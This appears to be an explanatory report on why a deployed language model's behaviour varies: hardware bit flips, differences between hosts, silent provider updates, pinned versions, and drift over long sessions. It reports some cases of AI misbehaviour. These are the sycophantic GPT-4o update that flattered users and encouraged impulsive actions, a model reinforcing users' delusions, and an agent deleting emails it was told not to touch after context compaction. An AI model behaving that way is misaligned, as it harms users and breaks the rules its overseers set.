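The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. A bf16 number has one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent code e and seven bits for the mantissa m, which holds the digits:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

The number 0.75, for example, has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 64. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it to 0.7539, and flipping the highest mantissa bit changes it to 0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises e from 126 to 254 and the value to about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Further arithmetic can turn such a number into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every result that depends on it.

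*TrainSDC* (2026) explains that flipping an exponent bit from zero to one enlarges a number, and the reverse shrinks it. For example, if the second-highest exponent bit of 0.75 changes from one to zero, the value falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The highest exponent bit is zero in any number smaller than 2, so flipping that bit always enlarges the number.

### Evidence from training

Altenbernd and colleagues tested how the position of a flipped bit affects training. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps and, in one iteration out of ten, flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some matrix multiplications. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaN, and flips in the next two raised the model's error. Flips in the mantissa or the sign bit had no noticeable effect.

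These faults were deliberately more frequent than those in real fleets. In later runs, most of the damage arose in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. A deployed model performs only the forward pass, so the results do not apply directly to serving. *TrainSDC* also proposes a remedy specific to training, which multiplies the training loss by a power of two before the backward pass so that more of the vulnerable exponent bits are already ones and a flip shrinks the value.

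The best-known figures on how often silent data corruption occurs also come from training. Google reported such events every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta counted six in 54 days, or one every nine days, while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Lockwood notes in *Silent data corruption* that Google did not explain exactly how it detected the events or whether it caught only errors in high-order bits. Both counts include only the corruption that engineers noticed.

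Meta (2025), in an account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of randomly flipped bits. At one per thousand, a fleet of 10,000 accelerators would have about ten faults, but Meta does not give a time period or estimate how many replies to users are wrong as a result.

### Evidence from inference

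In a serving fleet, a faulty chip can keep returning wrong results to thousands of users until someone finds it. Meta looks for such chips in three ways. Fleetscanner runs dedicated tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in application errors instead of running tests. According to Meta, it outperforms the test-based methods by 41 per cent. It may be less useful when a language model picks a wrong word, because that may not cause an application error.

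In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how faults affect answers by flipping one bit per trial in three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, using 13 sets of tasks. They flipped the bit either in an intermediate result, where the error occurs once, or in a stored weight, where it persists. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks that require longer answers.

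The effect of a fault depended on when it occurred. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered 84.00 per cent of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A calculation fault during the first token reduced this to 79.35 per cent, because that token contained the answer. A later calculation fault made no difference. In longer tasks such as writing code, a damaged weight did more harm than a single wrong calculation because it affected every later token.

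Huang and colleagues again found that flipping the highest exponent bit did the most damage. Phi's accuracy was 62.79 per cent with that bit flipped, compared with 80.46 to 92.89 per cent on the same questions for other bit positions. Some of these figures exceed the fault-free score, so the smaller differences are probably noise. The test used fp16, which has five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small number by 65,536. In bf16 the factor is 2¹²⁸, and bf16 recovered worst of the formats they compared.

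Other work on inference also finds that exponent flips do the most harm. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one random exponent flip in an early layer's weights reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6 per cent accuracy. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports that the few flips its detector missed were mostly in the least significant bits and caused no meaningful change in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

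Real defects, however, do not usually flip one random bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. About half of the corrupted values were zero, often because a defect in the control circuits had stopped a calculation. Fewer than 40 per cent of the rest had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits, whose flips are especially harmful, flipped least often. Only about 1 per cent of the corrupted values were infinity or NaN, so software that checks only for these would miss nearly all the corruption. The programs did simple arithmetic and did not include a language model, so the study did not measure how often a corrupted zero would change a model's reply.

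Operators can check for corruption without new hardware. Huang and colleagues had a model generate its first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82.20 per cent of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37 per cent. The method suits brief faults, since a permanently damaged circuit could make the same mistake both times. They also applied checksums to the most vulnerable multiplications, comparing the sum of the outputs with a sum predicted from the inputs. Protecting about 31 per cent of the multiplication work recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the lost accuracy.

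A symptom alone may not show whether hardware or software is at fault. One model that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a bit flip. Claude's users also saw stray Chinese characters, but the cause was a wrong setting.

### One set of weights, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts priced popular models within 5 per cent of the official rate, but varied widely in speed, context windows and the model variants they offered. Customers therefore cannot rely on price to tell hosts apart.

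Hosts may change how a model runs to increase speed or save memory. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), optimised inference engines generated text much faster than the standard Transformers library, particularly for models with 30 billion parameters. Four-bit quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of at most 16 levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3. Traffic changes the rounding in a model's calculations from one request to the next, but the rounding errors in quantized weights stay the same. A quantized replica can therefore give the same output each time a request is repeated, even if that output differs from the original model's.

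*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve eight-bit or lower-precision versions of models without explicitly saying so. However, a low bit count does not always mean that the host has changed the model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b natively stores most of its weights in a four-bit format.

The effects of the serving software are hard to separate from those of the weights. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) describes an experiment that compared five serving systems on the same hardware and at the same nominal precision. Even there, one system, Ollama, loaded its own version of the weights, so any difference in its scores could come from either the software or the weights.

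### Chat templates and tool calls

A host can use the right weights and still get much worse results. A chat template turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that a model reads, with markers for each speaker's turn. To use a tool, the model writes the call as text, and a parser in the serving software converts it into a structured request. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM engine. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

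The engineer found three causes:

- The template should have ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those options that the template function declared by name, and the option for this marker was not among them. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into lists, which the template did not expect. It printed the code for the list into the prompt.
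- The parser expected labels such as `functions.search:2`. If earlier messages used another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`, and the parser then discarded the whole call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting old labels before the model reads them.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 out of 1,325 attempted. Some of the failures were calls to tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to generating tokens that fit the available tools. The reliability with tools that customers saw in Kimi K2 came partly from this surrounding software.

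### Moonshot's test of other hosts

Moonshot created a public test after users complained about tool calls at other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from the official service. One measure is whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as the official one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

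Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that have the required format.

Moonshot ran the official service repeatedly to measure how consistent its results were. The average F1 was 84 per cent for the 0905 version of K2 and 76 per cent for K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. These averages gave a noise floor, and Moonshot set its thresholds a little lower, at 80 and 73 per cent. The table gives some of the results from November 15, 2025.

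| Host | Model | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | K2 0905 | 84% on average | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | K2 0905 | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | K2 0905 | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | K2 0905 | 80% or more | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | K2 0905 | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | K2 0905 | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |
| Moonshot AI (official) | K2 Thinking | 76% on average | 1,958 | 100% |
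| DeepInfra | K2 Thinking | 73% or more | 2,071 | 86.91% |
| Chutes | K2 Thinking | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |

Groq's calls were all in the right format, but it too often called a tool when the official service did not, or failed to call one when the official service did. Together matched the official service better on when to call a tool, but its calls were often in the wrong format. Its schema accuracy was close to that of three other hosts and to the 73 and 76 per cent that Moonshot measured for the SGLang and vLLM engines, so these hosts may have been running a standard engine without anything like the Enforcer. DeepInfra's results differed between the two models, so a host's good result on one version does not guarantee a good result on the next.

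Moonshot later replaced this test with a broader one. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The new test checks such settings first, then runs benchmarks that include images and long mathematical solutions, because cache faults and damage from quantization can go unnoticed in short answers.

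### An independent comparison

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, so independent measurements are useful. By August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was comparing hosts of gpt-oss-120b. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, published that month, Willison (2025) pointed out surprising differences in the hosts' scores on a mathematics competition. A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with a copy of the model that the firm runs itself from the official weights.

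Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes an index that gives equal weight to three sets of tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. A score of 100 per cent means that the host matches the reference copy, though scores can be slightly above 100 by chance. Each result has a 95 per cent confidence interval, and a host counts as different only if the interval excludes 100.

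Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts in November 2026. Google Vertex scored 78 per cent, Together 81, Groq 90 and Cerebras 92. The other eleven scored between 93 and 104. The spread was much narrower for Kimi K3, a newer and larger model. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* scored the hosts it had measured between 93 and 102 per cent.

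Low scores often had causes other than imprecise arithmetic. When it launched the index, Artificial Analysis reported that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37 per cent for the reference. It attributed such gaps to how hosts parse and format the calls. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, limited the length of replies so tightly that the model was cut off before it finished reasoning. The strictest scored half the reference or less on the academic questions.

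Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports similar problems from the group's own tests of several open models, run through different hosts on a graduate-level science exam. Some hosts cut replies off below their advertised limit. Requests for gpt-oss-120b that went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock did not carry the right reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. However, Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so some of the gaps it measured reflect overloaded servers rather than a change in what the model writes.

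Customers often cannot tell which of these causes applies to them. *DiFR* sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of zero, and scored how far the replies diverged from what a reference copy would have written. The scores varied substantially between hosts, but a high score could come from either heavy quantization or a harmless difference in the chat template.

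A host's score can also change over time. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* gave Google 72 per cent, Groq 86 and Cerebras 87, each four to six points below its November score. Of the twelve hosts scored on both dates, eleven rose and one fell by a point. It is unlikely that eleven hosts improved independently within three months. Between the two dates, Artificial Analysis corrected two answers in its long-document test, updated the model that grades it and increased the number of repeats, so changes to the test may explain at least part of the rise.

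## Changes to a served model that its name does not show

The faults at Anthropic in 2025 were accidents. Providers also change their models deliberately, often to improve them, and customers may not find out because the name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not disclose it publicly. An undisclosed change to a safety filter or a routing rule therefore counts even if the weights stay the same.

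### How a named endpoint changes

Many model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own name. From May 2024, DeepSeek kept the alias `deepseek-chat` while replacing the model behind it, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of that snapshot's release. Anthropic recommended that customers name a specific snapshot in any finished application.

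A provider can also redirect requests for one model to another. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on August 13, 2026, and from October 8 it answered requests for that model with `gemini-3.8-flash`. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested both models by having them decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. Both gave more money to graduates of elite universities, and the gap grew from 0.41 standard deviations with the older model to 0.61 with the newer one. A harness can redirect work too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users found Claude Code passing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs.

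An operator can also change what the model receives without changing the model itself. They can edit the system prompt or change the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In Kaplan's experiments, switching reasoning off exposed harmful tendencies from fine-tuning that had been almost invisible in answers with reasoning on. Operators can also change how the harness handles memory. A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend the earlier conversation with each one, and it can leave parts out.

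### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began reporting that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
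| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes altered the weights, and they did not affect programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API. A customer who monitored the models by sending fixed prompts to the API would therefore have found nothing wrong.

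Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. A dialog in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most of them left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more prominent. After hearing from more customers, Anthropic reversed the decision.

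The deletion of earlier reasoning began as an attempt to make resuming a session faster and cheaper. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic also caches the processed conversation to make the next request faster and cheaper, but discards the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after more than an hour would have to wait for the model to process the whole conversation again. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once at that point, to reduce processing, and then go back to sending the full history.

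Once triggered, a bug deleted all but the most recent block of Claude's reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, a new turn started and even the reasoning behind the current work was lost. For example, Claude might have decided before lunch not to rename a function because another program relied on it. After lunch it could still see the code but not that reason, so it might rename the function. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also kept changing the text of the conversation, so requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

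The length limits came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. It did not name the evaluation or say how much the score varies between runs, so it is hard to judge how much quality users lost.

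### Why Anthropic was slow to find the causes

The changes affected different users at different times. A programmer who never left a session idle would have had lower effort from the model until April 7, then nine normal days, then the length limits. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not easily distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

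The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, they ran Anthropic's automated review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

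Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that its review tool would be able to consult more repositories. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Any change that might reduce intelligence would have a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. The company reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

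Some outside evidence fits this account. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted away from researching a problem before editing and was reasoning less deeply. Another user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A commenter objected that the company had published benchmark results and then changed the system prompt without telling users.

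### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of such changes, though the models it tested are now long out of date. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots, so the study measured what would change for a customer who moved from one to the other. The table gives some of the revised paper's results, in per cent.

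| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about sums of squared digits | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as written | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
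| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 also answered fewer opinion survey questions, down from 97.6 per cent in March to 22.1 per cent in June. Its accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, although 12.2 per cent of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers to the survey questions varied between runs of the same version. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions in both months, but 27 per cent of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for March and 7.0 per cent for June. The rate of difference between versions was therefore about four times the higher of the two rates between runs.

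The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers and found a larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. The critique argued that GPT-4 had changed its behaviour but had not lost an ability.

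The revised paper added 500 composites and still found a large drop. However, the critique's composites had no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version may have recognised the composites with small factors and guessed at the rest. Much of the drop came from the June version not following an instruction to work step by step. Its average reply was about four characters long, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0.

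Formatting alone caused the fall in working code. In June, GPT-4 put extra quotation marks around its programs, probably so that they would display neatly, and the testing site rejected them. Once the extra text was removed, more of the June programs passed than the March ones. Formatting also helped the newer version in another test. When GPT-4 answered questions through LangChain, a framework for building applications, its score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent between March and June, partly because LangChain had been unable to parse its March replies.

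These results support the critique's distinction between ability and behaviour, but it is little help to someone whose software, like the shop's parser, depends on an exact format. The critique acknowledges that a change in behaviour can break applications customers have already built.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change in the weights themselves. After launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to it, focused on personality and helpfulness. Another update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

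The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to launch. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

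OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" could have received replies from the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a different system prompt. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block launches over behavioural problems even when other measures look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

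### A reversal under one name

Later that year, a model reversed its behaviour in a test while its name stayed the same. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model hold 14 conversations of 20 turns with `gpt-5-chat-latest` in October 2025, playing a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or in the early stages of mania. They compared these with mid-August conversations from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, that began with the same opening messages. GPT-5 graded both sets for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help.

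In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio. The model's name is an alias that, according to OpenAI, "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so OpenAI had broken no promise. But someone who relied on the August result in October would have wrongly expected more harmful behaviour than helpful.

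GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a change in the grading or the simulated user caused the reversal. The size of the shift is less certain, because Kirgis and colleagues used only 14 conversations and do not report how much two runs on the same day would differ. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their scores averaged 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of 2.6 to one.

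The same study found that a model accessed through an API may behave differently from the chatbot it is meant to represent. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website. System prompts, safety filters and routing can all differ between the two, and outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the difference in scores.

### What a pinned version promises

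Customers can avoid changes in what an alias points to by pinning, which means requesting a specific snapshot. Anthropic promises in its current documentation, *Model IDs and versioning*, that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change and that any updated model gets a new ID. A name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names with the 4.6 generation.

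The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens. Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour. Faults can have larger effects, as those in routing and sampling did in August 2025. Pinning a version would not have prevented those faults, and it would not have helped users of Claude Code in 2026, because the change was in the harness rather than the model.

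To test whether a pinned model's behaviour stays the same, Facchini sent the same 5,400 investment prompts to OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in September 2025 and September 2026, and measured nine effects of a founder's gender, origin and education on the amount invested. Taken together, the effects differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. A repeat five weeks after the second test showed no detectable change.

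This is moderate evidence that the pinned model's behaviour had changed. No single effect remained significant under the strictest analysis, which allowed for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects at once. The 2025 records also lack the label that shows which model answered. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI altered the serving system or replaced the model.

A pinned Claude model, `claude-fable-5-1`, changed sooner. The advantage of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, and this difference did hold under the strict analysis. If Anthropic kept its promise about the weights, something else must have caused the change, perhaps the serving infrastructure. But Facchini ran the test only once on each date, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the difference.

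Pinning also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot available. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By June 2026, Google and Mistral had shut down theirs, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Providers' notice periods ranged from nothing to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its notice period.

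### Connecting a safety test to the served version

Developers often publish safety evaluations, but customers need to know whether the results apply to the model now answering their requests. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offered model names with version labels, and seven published numerical safety results. Only two listed which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to trace a reply to an evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

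OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its results to a served model by naming a fixed snapshot in its reports, though some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions. Even when a report names a snapshot, customers have to trust that the provider's label is accurate.

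Stronger evidence is technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether Replicate is still serving the same files. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other hosts or any of the developers.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly found that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) met its full standard for public documentation. The standard required the documentation to identify a specific evaluated version, give an API label for the version being served, and state clearly which changes would require new tests or limit earlier safety claims.

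The audit also included four small probes of deployed models. One examined replies that steer a user towards something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. A second compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth and longest used deterministic settings to look for changes over 30 days. The probes showed that behaviour can vary with the type of reply, the host, the language and the date. No provider publicly linked the system it served to a specific evaluated version, so the audit could not establish what caused the differences or whether they fell outside what the safety tests had covered.

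## Change within a long conversation or agent run

Session drift can happen without any change to the served system, because the model's input changes as the conversation grows. By the fortieth message, the harness is sending a much longer text than at the first, and the model wrote much of it. For example, in the morning the shop's assistant might ask a manager to approve every refund above $100, then stop asking by the afternoon, although nobody has withdrawn the rule.

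### Early instructions lose influence

To produce each token, a model takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and the weights add up to one. An instruction of 200 tokens makes up 20% of a 1,000-token conversation but 0.2% of a 100,000-token one. Unless the model has learned to single the instruction out, its influence shrinks as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) credits this hypothesis to Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They tested LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, in conversation with itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

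Newer models also drift back towards their default manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models were told to be sarcastic or cold. Over many turns, the cold ones became warmer and the sarcastic ones less adversarial, though Gemini 2.5 Flash kept up its sarcasm better than the other two. Long contexts can also reduce accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier research that found losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent, even when all the relevant information was still in the context.

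Factors other than length also influence drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied persona drift, a departure from a model's usual character, by measuring the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The axis is the line from the average across characters to the model's default assistant, and a reply's position along it measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

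They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on how far the model has already moved, although earlier turns also shape what the user says.

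*ContextEcho* (2026) did find persona drift in coding, but in far longer sessions, including one of 9,643 agent steps. It tested 23 models from ten organisations, and neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier predicted how far it drifted. The models continued transcripts from other systems, so the results do not establish how far each would drift in its own session.

### A wrong early assumption persists

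People often reveal what they want a little at a time, and a model may guess the rest too soon. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini, simulating the user, gives one of these facts per message. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours instead of the correct five.

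The experiment covered 600 instructions in six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Each of 15 models, among them GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, split into a list of pieces in one message, and piece by piece over several messages. On average, models scored 39 per cent lower when they received the instruction piece by piece than when they received it whole. With the list, they kept 95.1 per cent of their score on the whole instruction, so the rewording involved in splitting it explains little of the loss.

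Laban and colleagues separated lost ability from lost consistency with two measures, calculated from the scores S of repeated attempts at one instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A typical model could still do the task in a good run, but its scores in good and bad runs now differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and kept relying on those answers after new facts contradicted them. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

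Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in multi-turn conversations than in single requests. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction arrived piece by piece, unreliability was still around 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Small differences, such as rounding differences, can lead to different early guesses, which each later turn then builds on.

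These models are now old, but *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found a similar pattern. The study ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models that answered factual questions, mostly with the help of a search system. When the search system used the whole conversation as its query, splitting the question lowered scores by 11.7 per cent. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47 per cent, from 13.4 to 19.7 points. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, even though its unreliability nearly doubled.

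### Summaries drop rules

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, the harness usually has a model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what will be needed in the rest of the session. If the prediction is wrong, later summaries cannot recover the missing information, because each is based on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that they can only discard more.

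A standing rule is easily lost in compaction because the work can continue without it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

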